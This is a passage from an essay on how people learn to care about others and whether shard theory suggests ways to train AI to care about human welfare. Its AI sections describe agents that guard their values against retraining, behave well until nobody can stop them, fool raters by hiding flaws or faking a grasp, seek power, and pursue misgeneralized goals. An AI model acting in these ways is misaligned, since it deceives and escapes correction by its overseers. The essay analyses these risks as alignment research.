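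In 1997, Blair and colleagues reported that pictures of people in distress produced a weaker skin response in psychopathic offenders than in other offenders, while threatening pictures affected both groups about equally. This supports the theory, but a study of adults can't show whether the weaker response came first or developed over years of hurting people.

In young children, psychologists measure callous-unemotional traits rather than diagnosing psychopathy. These traits include little guilt, empathy or concern for others. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, cite a review which found that children with these traits react weakly to other people's fear and distress, as Blair would expect. The review also found that they respond abnormally to signs that they are about to be punished themselves, which fits Millidge's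 suggestion that psychopaths have a faulty reward model in general, rather than a specific insensitivity to others. Blair later broadened his theory to include problems in learning what leads to reward and punishment.

### Inherited risk and a mother's praise

Genes matter a good deal for callous-unemotional traits. In *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020) studied 8,958 pairs of twins and attributed 76.5 per cent of the differences in children's starting levels of these traits to genes. Studies of adopted children show more clearly how genes and upbringing combine.

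Luke Hyde and his colleagues used data from an American study of 561 adopted children, most of whom joined their adoptive families within days of birth. The researchers asked the biological mothers about their own serious antisocial behaviour. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers filmed them tidying up with their adoptive mothers for three minutes and, for 334 of the families, counted the mothers' remarks such as "good job". The adoptive mothers reported on the children's callous-unemotional behaviour when the children were 27 months old.

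Children whose biological mothers had been more antisocial were more callous, though these women hadn't raised them. A one standard deviation increase in the mother's antisocial behavior was associated with a 0.16 standard deviation increase in the child's callousness. Praise was associated with a decrease of similar size, 0.19, even after Hyde and his colleagues controlled for how callous the child had been at 18 months. The inherited risk mattered only when adoptive mothers praised little. The association between the biological mother's antisocial behavior and the child's callousness was then 0.24, compared with 0.01 when adoptive mothers praised a lot.

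The inherited part favours theories in which children are born with different sensitivity to other people, such as Blair's and Byrnes's. The effect of praise favours accounts in which reinforcement builds care. Together, the two findings resemble the case of Ben, whose genes gave him a weaker reward, except that here a parent's extra rewards seem to make up for the weakness.

But the mothers praised their children for putting toys away, not for being kind. A mother who often says "good job" in three minutes is probably warmer and more patient all day, and her warmth may matter rather than the praise. The same mothers described their children's behaviour, so those inclined to praise may have given more favourable reports. Trentacosta, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Callous-Unemotional Behaviors and Harsh Parenting*, describe influences in both directions, with callous behaviour and harsh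 parenting each associated with more of the other later.

The children may have inherited something other than a lack of sympathy. Waller, Trentacosta and colleagues (2016) studied temperament in the same sample in *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous–unemotional behaviour*. According to the summary in *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents*, fearless biological mothers had children who were fearless at 18 months, and these children were more callous at 27 months. Biological mothers who showed little interest in closeness with others also had more callous children, but the children's own interest in closeness at 18 months didn't explain this link.

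The route through fearlessness fits spillover surprisingly well. A girl who is rarely frightened has little experience of fear, so little of its badness can spill over to the sight of a frightened brother. Heyes's theory makes the same prediction, because a child can't link frightened faces with a feeling she rarely has. Byrnes could reply that his predictors also learn from the child's own feelings. The result is hardest to reconcile with the simple smile detector, which doesn't depend on fear, although a fearless child might also learn less from being told off.

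### Children raised in institutions

In the late twentieth century, many babies in Romanian orphanages had no regular contact with a caring adult. If people learn to care about others through rewarding encounters with them, these children should have learned less. Spillover alone predicts no such loss, because the children had plenty of their own distress to generalise from.

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania, most of them from institutions. When the adoptees were about 15, Kumsta and colleagues sent families a questionnaire on callous-unemotional traits. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) reports that parents' ratings on average exceeded a suggested cut-off for elevated traits, but the teenagers' ratings of themselves did not.

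If missing rewards were the cause, more time in an institution should have led to more callousness. The adoptees with high scores had not spent significantly longer in institutions than the others, but the difference came close to statistical significance, and the sample was too small to rule out a real effect.

The high scores are also hard to interpret. Of the 22 high scorers with a psychiatric assessment, 19 had no conduct disorder, a diagnosis for children who persistently harm others or break serious rules. Pasalich and colleagues report that high scores in this sample went with difficulties resembling autism. Some of these teenagers may therefore have had trouble noticing what other people felt, rather than not caring about it.

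Others may have learned to suppress their feelings. Pasalich and colleagues describe a form of callousness in which children who have suffered trauma "switch off" emotions they would otherwise feel strongly. Such children tend to be anxious, but Kumsta's high scorers were no more likely than the rest to have an anxiety disorder, which makes this explanation less likely for them.

Studies of adopted children can't rule out that families chose the healthiest or friendliest ones. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children at random. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, researchers recruited 136 children, with an average age of 22 months, from six institutions and drew names from a hat to decide who would go to specially trained foster families. The other children continued with their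 usual care.

In *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) assessed 95 of these children at age 12, along with 50 who had never lived in an institution. The children from institutions had more callous-unemotional traits than the others. Among the boys from institutions, those assigned to foster care had fewer of these traits than those assigned to usual care.

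This is the best evidence that early care can change how much a child comes to care about others, but it isn't very robust. Pasalich and colleagues point out that the foster care and usual care groups as a whole did not differ significantly in their average scores. Children in usual care were 7.2 times as likely to score more than two standard deviations above the average, but with a cut-off that high, the figure must depend on a small number of children. The researchers also couldn't assess 41 of the original 136 children. None of the three accounts explains why only boys should benefit.

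Humphreys and colleagues also found that boys assigned to foster families had caregivers who responded more to their distress. This responsiveness accounted for at least part of the benefit, whereas the caregivers' warmth did not. If a smile detector were the main source of care, warmth should have mattered more, since warm people presumably smile more. Pairing fits the result better, because when a foster mother comforts a crying boy, he feels relief in the company of someone who is paying attention to him. On Byrnes's account, this relief would also help make her a friend, whose feelings then matter to him.

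The draw from the hat determined which boys got a foster family, but not how responsive that family was. A boy who was easily comforted may have encouraged people to comfort him, and may have been more likely to grow up caring however they responded. The finding about warmth may also not hold elsewhere, since *Warmth and reciprocity with mothers, and young children's resilience to exposure* describes an earlier study that followed children from infancy, in which a mother's warmth and her sensitivity each predicted fewer callous-unemotional traits.

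## Whether the account gives a recipe for training AI to care about people

The Bucharest trial suggests that adults can change how much a boy comes to care about others by changing how they respond to him. Pope and Turner hoped for something similar with AI. If simple rewards can turn a baby into an adult who wants strangers to be well, engineers might be able to arrange rewards that make an AI want the same.

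### Copying the process

Pope gave Filan two reasons for studying how people form values. The modest one is that anyone who wants an AI to respect human values should find out what those values are and where they come from. The ambitious one is that the best way to give an AI human values may be to let it form them as people do.

Pope compares this to copying an old painting. A camera and a printer will match the colours more exactly than a painter would. But a painter who works with brushes and paint will also reproduce things the camera misses, such as the texture of the brush strokes and the smell of the paint, even if nobody told him they mattered. Pope thinks human values also have features that are easy to miss. His example, taken from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is boredom. An AI that shared every human value except a dislike of repetition might create one pleasant experience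 and repeat it forever. Since nobody can list every feature that matters, Pope would rather have a rough copy of them all than a perfect copy of only the listed ones.

Filan replied that the people who know what they want are still around, so engineers could look for a method that pulls an AI towards what those people want. Pope doubts that such a method exists. He says that only deep learning, the training of large neural networks, currently produces capable AI, and that it doesn't give an AI a goal the engineers have chosen. For example, GPT-4's training reduced its errors in predicting text, but GPT-4 doesn't have the goal of reducing those errors.

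The painting analogy has a weakness, however. A painter can copy another painter's work because both have hands, eyes and brushes. An AI is much less like a human, so engineers would have to know which parts of human development to reproduce. On Pope and Turner's account, a reward for smiles might be enough, whereas on Byrnes's account, engineers would need the person signal and everything that depends on it. They would also copy the faults of human development, such as favouritism towards one's own group.

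### From diamonds to people

In 2022 Turner wrote a training story, a step-by-step account of how a training process would produce an AI with a particular motivation. The AI in his story wants diamonds. Turner chose them because people disagree about what a good future contains, but can usually agree on whether something is a diamond. The AI is even allowed to kill everyone, as long as it makes lots of diamonds. The story goes roughly like this:

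1. A network learns to predict images, text and other data, then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom are walking towards diamonds. It now has a concept of a diamond.
2. Engineers reward the robot for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object. Only the concept of a diamond separates the good cases from the bad ones, so the influence "if there's a diamond, approach it" gains strength.
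3. The tasks get harder and include mazes and games of chess, but each one ends beside a diamond. The AI also comes to value winning games and gaining power. The diamond shard grows most, because a diamond is present at every reward.
4. Eventually the AI understands its own training. It predicts that losing its interest in diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it protects that interest from further change.

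The second step has to come early, before the robot knows about its training. Until then it can't pretend to like diamonds to get through training, so its behaviour shows what it has really learned.

Turner made up the details and didn't present the story as a forecast. He expected a version with human values to be harder, though not impossible. For that version, he wanted only an AI that really helps people, among other goals, rather than one that maximises human values perfectly.

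If we put human welfare in place of diamonds, four things must hold:

- The learner already has a concept of people being well.
- Reward arrives when people are better off.
- Credit goes to that concept, and not to people's approval or ratings.
- The resulting influence forms early and survives further training.

The AI's desire for power is also a much bigger problem when the goal is to make it care about people. In the diamond story, training can succeed even if nobody survives.

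### Does the learner know what welfare is?

One reader pointed out that language models already contain a great deal of information about diamonds, including their crystal structure, uses and price. They also contain a lot of information about what makes people's lives go well, so the first condition looks fairly easy to meet.

A diamond's crystal structure settles whether an unclear case counts as a diamond, but nothing similar settles whether a woman with dementia is better off at home, where she might fall, or in a care home she hates. Turner thinks an AI can do without an exact definition, because typical diamonds activate its diamond concept most strongly and so it will prefer them. An AI that cared about welfare would similarly start with clear cases, such as people who are healthy, fed and free to do as they like. This should work for everyday help, but less well if a powerful AI changes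 people's lives in ways that produce mostly unclear cases.

The researcher John Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely than human values as a whole to be "natural abstractions", meaning concepts that very different learners would all arrive at. He isn't very confident of this, and he adds that even niceness and cooperation may be natural only in a world populated mainly by human minds.

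Another reader proposed people's ability to achieve whatever goals they have as a simpler target than welfare. An AI could then help people without knowing their values. A critic objected that the easiest way to make someone more capable might be to change them drastically, including their goals.

### Who decides that someone is better off?

In the diamond story, the engineers know when to give a reward because they put the diamond at the end of the maze themselves. They can't do the same with people's welfare, so they have to base rewards on things they can measure.

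In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, proposed a way to do this. They expect future AI agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements such as heart rate, exam results or profits. A user would name a goal, and a neural network would choose which measurements to reward, then adjust its choice according to how satisfied the user was.

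Byrnes (2025) criticised this plan in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, arguing that choosing among a hundred measurements doesn't help if every combination rewards something terrible. Suppose a man asks to get fitter, and the reward depends on how many steps he takes. The agent could earn more by strapping his step counter to a paint shaker, or by threatening to kill him unless he exercises. If his satisfaction also counts, the agent could force him to say he is satisfied. Silver suggested that an agent could respond to signs of human distress and happiness, but the agent could also find ways to produce those signs directly.

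Rewarding an AI for helping people is also difficult because the benefits can take a long time to appear. An operation can hurt for weeks before the patient feels better, and a pupil may not thank a strict teacher for twenty years. The reward must either come long after the decisions that helped or depend on someone's guess about whether they will help.

### Welfare or approval?

Turner expects the AI in his story to care only a little about human approval, because approval caused few of its rewards. If the AI were trained to promote human welfare instead of diamonds, somebody would have to judge whether people were better off, so nearly every reward would follow somebody's approval. The AI could then learn to value either approval or welfare, like the adult who could learn to value either a child's smile or the child's welfare.

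Engineers could check some of the judgments, and the delta rule can be used to estimate how much checking they would need. Suppose an agent's plans have two features, "people will be better off" and "the rater will approve". The rater gives a reward of 1 to plans she approves of and 0 to the rest. If inspectors catch a tenth of her mistakes and correct the reward, a plan that only wins approval gets an average reward of 0.9, and a plan that only helps people gets 0.1. The weights on approval and welfare settle at those values. For welfare to outweigh approval, the inspectors would have to correct more than half of the rater's mistakes. The agent must also be unable to predict which plans they will check, or it will learn to help people only when an inspection is likely, much as the boy learned to steal only when his mother wasn't looking.

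Raters do make mistakes of this kind. One critic of shard theory mentioned a robot that learned to hold its gripper in front of the camera so that it seemed to have picked up an object. The same critic imagined an AI that designs factories. People mark down a design because it obviously pollutes, and the AI learns to suggest designs whose pollution is harder to see.

Turner replied that when a design fools the rater, reward strengthens whatever thoughts produced the design, and these may not have been about deception. He is right about the first such design. But hidden pollution keeps earning reward and visible pollution doesn't, so the designs will tend towards hidden pollution even if the AI never thinks about deceiving anyone.

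### Rewarding an AI when it makes you smile

Turner asked other researchers what would go wrong with an even simpler recipe. Someone watches an AI through a webcam while it learns increasingly difficult skills, and presses a reward button whenever something it does makes them smile. Turner asked what the AI would value once it was as intelligent as a person.

He said he didn't know. He expected the AI to develop a collection of influences that apply in different situations, such as a tendency to tell a joke when someone is near, and guessed that the outcome might be bad but not horrible. He was responding to a familiar worry that such an AI would paralyse people's faces into a smile. This would happen only if one literal goal dominated all the others, which he saw little reason to expect.

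One researcher answered that training is more likely to produce a few simple goals and a general ability to plan than a separate habit for every situation, because they take up less of the network. The goals would also have to predict reward almost perfectly, or training would replace them with something better. The AI would therefore end up with a few simple proxies for reward, which needn't include anyone's happiness.

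Simplicity depends, though, on what the learner already knows. Turner argues that a network with a concept of a diamond needs only a small change to start approaching diamonds. Similarly, a small change could lead a network with a good concept of happiness to value happiness. But the smile and the button are just as simple for such a network, and they predict the reward better.

Other researchers were less worried about which proxy an AI would end up pursuing. One argued that almost any mixture of goals would lead a capable AI to gather resources and take power from people, because power helps with nearly everything. Another said he told such stories, which he had never meant as predictions, because nobody knew how to rule them out and he wanted an argument that would rule them out.

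### Correction by equals

One critic of shard theory argued that people turn out cooperative because they live among others whose feedback they can't ignore, but a much more powerful AI could ignore that feedback.

Turner replied that differences in power don't directly affect learning. When a friend scolds a boy, the boy changes only because of the reinforcement events this causes in his brain. If engineers can cause similar events in an AI, it shouldn't matter who is more powerful. Another defender of the theory added that engineers control an AI's rewards completely, which gives them more power over it than any parent has over a child.

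Power still matters indirectly, because people can only reward what they can see. The critic thought feedback works among people because they can't reliably deceive each other. Another reader also argued that even clever people without real concern for others tend to give themselves away, including when they know somebody is judging their character, citing an investor with a talent for spotting dishonest founders. People have always lived among judges about as clever as themselves, but an AI far more capable than its judges might be able to fake everything. The objection is therefore about whether reinforcement strengthens concern for people's approval or for their welfare, and Turner's reply doesn't resolve it.

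Good feedback may not be enough either. Another participant pointed out that psychopaths grow up in the same society as everyone else, which suggests that the inborn reward system matters too.

### Would the value survive?

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the diamond story soon after it appeared. He argued that rewards for approaching diamonds won't make a robot intelligent, so the engineers also have to set it tasks that require thinking. Those tasks, he said, will strengthen other goals too, such as understanding the world. Turner answered that his story already includes such tasks, and that other goals do no harm if the interest in diamonds remains strong.

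Soares also expected the robot to learn values that were close to the intended one but wrong. It might value glittering things, or being near diamonds rather than there being more of them. Turner agreed that this was one of the main ways the story could fail, but he didn't see why such values would replace an interest in diamonds rather than exist alongside it.

Soares worried mainly about what would happen once the AI began to think about its own values and resolve conflicts between them. A person who loves mocking outsiders and feels only faintly uneasy about it may still eventually decide to stop, so an AI might likewise give up a strong interest in diamonds. Turner replied that an AI that mostly wants diamonds would reject any change that led to fewer of them. He thinks people give up mockery because it directly opposes other strong values, such as kindness, whereas an AI that wants both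 diamonds and staples can divide its resources between them.

This reply works less well for human welfare, because an AI that wants people to be well and also wants power over them will often have to choose between the two, while an AI that wants diamonds and power can usually have both.

One reader suggested that the values that guide the AI's thinking about itself are the most likely to survive. Most people want ice cream when they see it, but few would organise their lives around protecting that desire. If curiosity or a desire for power guided most of the AI's planning, the AI might treat kindness the way people treat their desire for ice cream. Another reader proposed rewarding the AI for reaching the right conclusions while it reflects. But by then the AI would understand its training, so it could give the right answers without meaning them.

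### Is niceness a human quirk?

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares extended his criticism to kindness. He was responding to the hope that a young mind will usually turn out kind if it grows up among others and is rewarded for getting along with them. His argument has four premises.

The first is that kindness helped our ancestors have more children, probably by making alliances easier to form, and that other traits could have had the same effect. An AI might instead build a reputation for honesty, or let its allies inspect its thoughts. Byrnes replied that this is an argument about evolution, while shard theorists want to copy what happens within one lifetime. He agreed that trying to evolve kind AIs would be a bad idea.

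Second, Soares thinks human kindness depends on many details, such as how long someone's patience lasts, what counts as cheating and how people guard against exploitation. An AI that filled in these details differently could be kind in most situations and then turn on people for reasons they never thought to look for. A reviewer of the shard theory essays answered that engineers can study the human mind as it is, without repeating the history that produced it. He also didn't think they should aim for everyday human niceness. He thought the hard part was getting an AI to care about anyone else at all.

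The third premise matters most for this account. Soares finds it plausible that people model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain can easily hurt. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or several separate parts that each serve some of pain's functions. It would then have no reason to represent human feelings in the same form as its own states, and it could understand people without feeling anything for them.

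This objection is strongest against spillover and reinforced simulation. Defenders of spillover can argue, as the reader's comment *I expected quite different argument for empathy* does, that simulating people is the easiest way to predict them. But that shortcut works for humans because their brains are alike. It would help most AIs predict copies of themselves, not people.

The reviewer accepted that empathy may depend on a particular design. If so, he said, engineers should treat that design as a requirement, and he expected them to make some similar choices anyway because machine learning tends to find easy shortcuts. Byrnes would rather understand the inborn drives behind kindness and adapt them. He thinks copying them exactly would almost certainly go badly, because they might work only in a creature with a human body that grows up at human speed in a human family.

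The last premise is that an AI would lose its kindness once it reflected on its values. Suppose an AI notices that it cares about a smiling person in front of its camera but not about people far away. It could resolve the inconsistency by caring about everyone or by caring about nobody. The reviewer thought that an AI that already valued altruism, and wanted to go on valuing it, would avoid caring about nobody. He agreed that it is difficult to get an AI to have those values in the first place.

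Turner suggested calling kindness "contingent" rather than "unnatural", since it occurs reliably in people. "Contingent" fits the evidence better. Soares shows that kindness depends on how a mind works and learns, which is a good reason not to expect it by default, but he doesn't show that engineers can't find the conditions that produce it.

### No known reward for care

Byrnes thinks those conditions exist but nobody has found them. He expects the agents that Silver and Sutton describe to understand people very well and care about them no more than a psychopath does. Someone with no social instincts who sees a man queueing for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but will join the queue only if they want some themselves. Most people also feel some pull to copy others, particularly those they admire. Byrnes attributes this pull to inborn rewards, which an AI won't have unless someone builds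 them in.

If he is right, an agent that has been rewarded for cooperating whenever it benefits from doing so will stop when it no longer benefits. Shard theorists could reply that learned values can differ from rewards, as they do in people who avoid heroin, so an agent might come to care about people even if its rewards were badly designed. Byrnes agrees that values and rewards can differ, but he sees no reason to expect the difference to be in our favour.

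Engineers normally deal with bad rewards by watching what an agent does, switching it off, changing something and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work for some years and then fail, because an agent that plans well enough will foresee that bad behaviour leads to changes it doesn't want, and will behave well until nobody can stop it. Rewarding it only for what happens in the next hour would reduce the danger, but would also remove the long-term planning that makes such agents useful.

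Byrnes repeated his prediction in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). But he thinks a solution probably exists, and in *Reward Function Design* he treats human social instincts as evidence that suitable reward functions are possible.

Turner's position is closer to this than it sounds. He argued that a simple recipe might work even if nobody could show in advance that it would. A critic replied that engineers have to make many choices along the way, and a recipe that works with only some of them isn't much use until they know which ones. The objection seems right for an AI that could do great harm, since nobody could safely test the recipe first.

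### A child and a language model

Pope thinks language models learn much as people do. Both get most of their abilities by predicting what comes next, and reinforcement then steers those abilities. But a language model reads an enormous amount of text before it receives any reward, while a child gets rewards from birth. Pope mentions a technique from 2023 that narrows this gap. Engineers mark good and bad text during the first stage of training, so the model learns to tell the two apart as it reads.

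| | Child | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Idea of welfare when rewards begin | None | Detailed |
| Idea of being trained | None | Detailed, from reading about it |
| Source of reward | Inborn circuits | Mostly people's ratings and automatic tests |
| How others' behaviour becomes its own | By wanting to copy them | By predicting their words |

Reading text before reinforcement begins clearly helps a language model learn the concept of welfare. Because the model then has concepts of both smiles and welfare before its first reward, smiles don't have the head start over welfare that they have when a baby learns.

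A language model has also read about ratings, reward and how engineers train AI. In Turner's story, the robot had to learn to value diamonds before it could understand any of this, because after that it could be pretending. A language model may know what its trainers want to see before it gets its first reward. So its reading helps a concern for people form early, but also makes it harder to tell whether that concern has formed.

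The last row of the table matters most for kindness. Byrnes points out that a language model that learns to predict what a kind person would write next also learns to write it. A child who hears kind words doesn't automatically say them. She may want to try skateboarding if a friend she admires starts, but lose interest if someone she despises does. A language model can therefore behave kindly before anyone has rewarded it, which neither Pope and Turner's smile detector nor Byrnes's inborn circuit would explain. Byrnes accepts that such models seem nice as some evidence that they are, with several caveats.

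This also weakens Soares's point about shared machinery, because a language model uses the same network to predict people's words and to produce its own. But the model has no hunger or injuries to be penalized for, so it has no bad experiences of its own whose value could generalize to ours.

Reading does little to ensure that reward comes when people are better off, or that credit goes to their welfare rather than their approval. A language model could act as the judge, using a written description of welfare. But *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), also by Byrnes, warns that the kinds of agent he expects next will have reward functions written in code, not ordinary language. Even a judge that understands ordinary language sees only part of what happened, and a capable learner can exploit whatever the judge misses.

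How much this matters depends on how much of a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement. In April 2025 Byrnes wrote that language models owed their abilities overwhelmingly to imitating human text, and that dishonest and callous behaviour was increasing as reinforcement played a larger role. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that reinforcement's share had kept growing, so Byrnes should be less sure that imitation still mattered most. The reader also thought an optimist might expect models to keep the human-like goals they had learned by imitation, even as reinforcement made them more capable. That would require later rewards to preserve the imitated kindness even when an unkind answer would earn a better rating.

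## What experiments with artificial learners show

Researchers can record every reward that shapes an artificial agent, then remove one and train the agent again, which nobody can do with a child. They also choose the reward function and can train many copies that differ in only one respect. The agents are far simpler than children, but experiments with them show what a particular reward is enough to produce.

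### Noticing a need and sharing it

Brown capuchin monkeys will share food through a mesh with a monkey that has none. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) turns this into a game for two agents. The Possessor has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to the Partner, which can't do anything for itself. An agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step, and only food restores it. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps, the game ends.

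The Possessor's reward comes from regulating its energy, much as an animal regulates hunger. Its *drive* measures how far its energy is from a healthy level, and its reward is the amount by which the drive falls. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. A hungry Possessor that eats therefore gets a reward of about 2.9, ignoring a scaling constant. It gets no reward for feeding the Partner. Passing food instead of eating also carries a 10 per cent risk that its own energy will drop, which reduces its reward by about 0.3 on average.

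Yoshida and Man compared two changes to this set-up. One let the Possessor see whether the Partner was hungry. The other made half of the Partner's drive count as the Possessor's own:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

Feeding a hungry Partner then brings a reward of about 1.5, which easily outweighs the risk.

Possessors that could see the Partner's hunger but didn't share that hunger rarely passed any food. Those that shared the hunger kept both agents alive, but if they couldn't also see it, they passed food constantly as a precaution. Possessors that both saw and shared the hunger passed food mainly when the Partner needed it.

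In a later version, described in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), the Possessor had to work out the Partner's hunger from its expression, a set of five numbers that depended on energy in the same way for both agents. The Possessor knew its own energy, so it could learn what its own expressions meant and then read the Partner's. It also had to fetch the food from one end of a row of squares and carry it to the other. The table shows how many steps both agents survived, averaged over 20 training runs.

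| What the Possessor had | Learned to read expressions | Didn't learn to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the Partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| A share in the Partner's drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

Among Possessors that learned to read expressions, sharing the drive improved survival by far more than the margins of error. The difference between 2,147 and 2,625 is within those margins, so sight may have added nothing to survival here. Sharing the drive seemed to help even when the Possessor's reading of the Partner was random, which Yoshida and Man didn't expect and can't yet explain. But those results are much less certain, and the margin of error around 1,125 is wide enough to include 368.

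This resembles Heyes's account of how babies learn to match expressions with feelings. But the Possessor has an easier task because, unlike a baby, it can observe its own expressions.

### Predicting a partner without caring about them

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, found the same gap between understanding and concern in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent judges a move by a weighted average:

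value = (1 − λ) × own points + λ × partner's points

The researchers set λ, which is 0 for a selfish agent. The table gives the value of each move when λ is 0 and when it is 0.6.

| Partner's move | λ = 0: cooperate | λ = 0: defect | λ = 0.6: cooperate | λ = 0.6: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Defects | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The selfish agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does, so predicting the partner more accurately gives it no reason to cooperate in that round. In 100-round games, pairs of selfish agents never cooperated with each other, even when they had an extra system for learning their partner's behaviour. When two agents had the same system and a λ of 0.6, they both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds.

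This supports the earlier objection to reinforced simulation, that a salesman can become very good at reading customers without caring about them. Learning about a partner did help agents that already cared a little, raising mutual cooperation from 47 to 53 per cent when λ was 0.4 and the partner was cooperative.

Planning further ahead helped much more, but only with a partner that copied the agent's last move. When agents with a λ of 0.3 planned two moves ahead instead of one, their rate of cooperation with such a partner rose from 47 to 95 per cent, and they earned more themselves. An observer who saw only their behaviour might conclude that they had come to care more, though λ hadn't changed.

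Agents with a λ of 0.6 prefer to cooperate even with a partner that always defects, as the last row of the table shows. Against selfish agents they fell behind by 4.99 points a round, almost the maximum possible. People usually stop helping someone who exploits them. In Byrnes's theory, they can stop because friendship can turn into enmity, which also lets them enjoy the other person's suffering. Albarracin and colleagues did not give their agents this switch, which made them both kinder and easier to exploit.

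### Judging others by one's own rewards

Other researchers have built agents that use their own experience to estimate how well someone else is doing, which is close to Millidge's idea of spillover. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) put a simulated robot in a room with a cat that wandered at random. Either could harm the other in a collision, depending on their positions. The robot got a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in working order, and it learned to estimate how good or bad each situation was for itself. It then applied the same estimates to the cat's situation, as if the two had swapped places.

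A selfishness setting determined how much weight the robot gave to its own situation relative to the cat's. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they were slower to learn how to survive, because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room.

In a second game, a robot and a simulated human collected nine batteries. Each player's first battery was worth 1 to that player, the second 0.9, and so on. The nine batteries were worth 5.4 in total if the robot took them all, but 7.4 if they were split five and four. The batteries were shared most equally when the robot gave equal weight to itself and the human. When it gave itself too little weight, it took fewer than the human.

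Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, used the same idea in harder games with several learners. In Clean Up, one of these games, five agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. The apples stop growing if waste fills a river, but an agent gets no reward for cleaning the river. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards, then applies those predictions to what it sees the others do.

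The researchers also gave the agents a social preference. Some wanted the others to do well on average. Others disliked inequality:

reward = own reward − a × (how far behind the others) − b × (how far ahead)

The table compares them with ordinary agents, which had no social preference, and with agents that could see everyone's actual rewards. The figures are averages over eight training runs.

| Agents | Apples eaten by the group | Apples eaten by the poorest agent |
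|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 248 | 5 |
| See rewards, want others to do well | 1,530 | 0 |
| Estimate rewards, want others to do well | 1,286 | 83 |
| See rewards, dislike inequality | 964 | 96 |
| Estimate rewards, dislike inequality | 1,353 | 252 |

The group that ate the most apples split into agents that ate and agents that cleaned, and the poorest got none. A preference for the others' *average* reward doesn't protect any particular agent. The agents in the last row divided the apples and the work almost equally. They also considered what an agent could expect to earn soon, so they didn't mistake an agent that was cleaning for one that would stay poor.

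Small changes in the game could make a social preference harmful, because an agent that dislikes being behind can catch up by hurting whoever is ahead. In another game, an agent could give up 1 point to fire a beam that took 50 from its target. When agents that disliked inequality could see each other's rewards, the group finished with an average total of −1,935, which is possible only if they fired at each other.

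The same game shows that a group can do well without its members caring about each other. A control agent that ignored the others and rescaled its own reward scored highest on a measure that combines how much a group earns with how equally it shares the earnings.

Judging others by one's own rewards also assumes that everyone wants the same things. Mohamed and colleagues tested a case where this is false by making apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents. The agents that estimated others' rewards still shared more equally than those that could see those rewards, but no group gave more apples to the agents that valued apples more. Bussmann and colleagues give a simpler example: a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat wouldn't. Soares's worry about AI is a larger version of this problem.

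### How much of the care was in the program

These experiments don't show that spillover lasts. In the earlier example, prediction errors gradually removed the value of the brother's hug, but the artificial agents couldn't be corrected this way. Mohamed and colleagues trained each agent's reward predictions only on that agent's own experience, and Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor's reading of expressions only on its own. In both studies, the program then applied what the agent had learned to others without updating it on the results.

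This is much like Byrnes's proposal that the brain's predictors stop learning while they respond to someone else's feelings. The experiments show that a learner built this way can keep helping, but not that the brain works this way.

| Experiment | What the agent learned | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | How good its own situations are | Imagined swap of places, selfishness setting |
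| Yoshida and Man | When to share, how to read expressions | Half of the Partner's drive |
| Albarracin and colleagues | How its partner behaves | The value of λ |
| Mohamed and colleagues | What brings it reward | The social preference and its strength |

In every case, the researchers decided that another agent's welfare would matter and how much. Mohamed and colleagues also tried 108 combinations of settings for the five-agent version of Clean Up before choosing which to test. The agents learned a lot about how to help, but they didn't learn to care from rewards for something else. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) proposes going further by telling an AI to maximise the rewards of everyone it knows about.

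### Coins and the right-hand wall

Pope and Turner's account depends on what a learner comes to want when several things accompany its reward. The best-known test used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids monsters and lava to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so going right and going to the coin brought the same reward. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

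*CoinRun* (2023) repeated this with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent for a program that moved and jumped to the right at random. Learning to avoid lava and monsters could account for the difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

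The coin seems to have had a little influence in the original experiment, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that ignored coins would have, but going right clearly mattered more. The delta rule would have given the two features equal weight if they had started equal. But an agent can learn that going right is useful before it has learned anything about coins, so going right probably had a head start, as smiles do for a baby.

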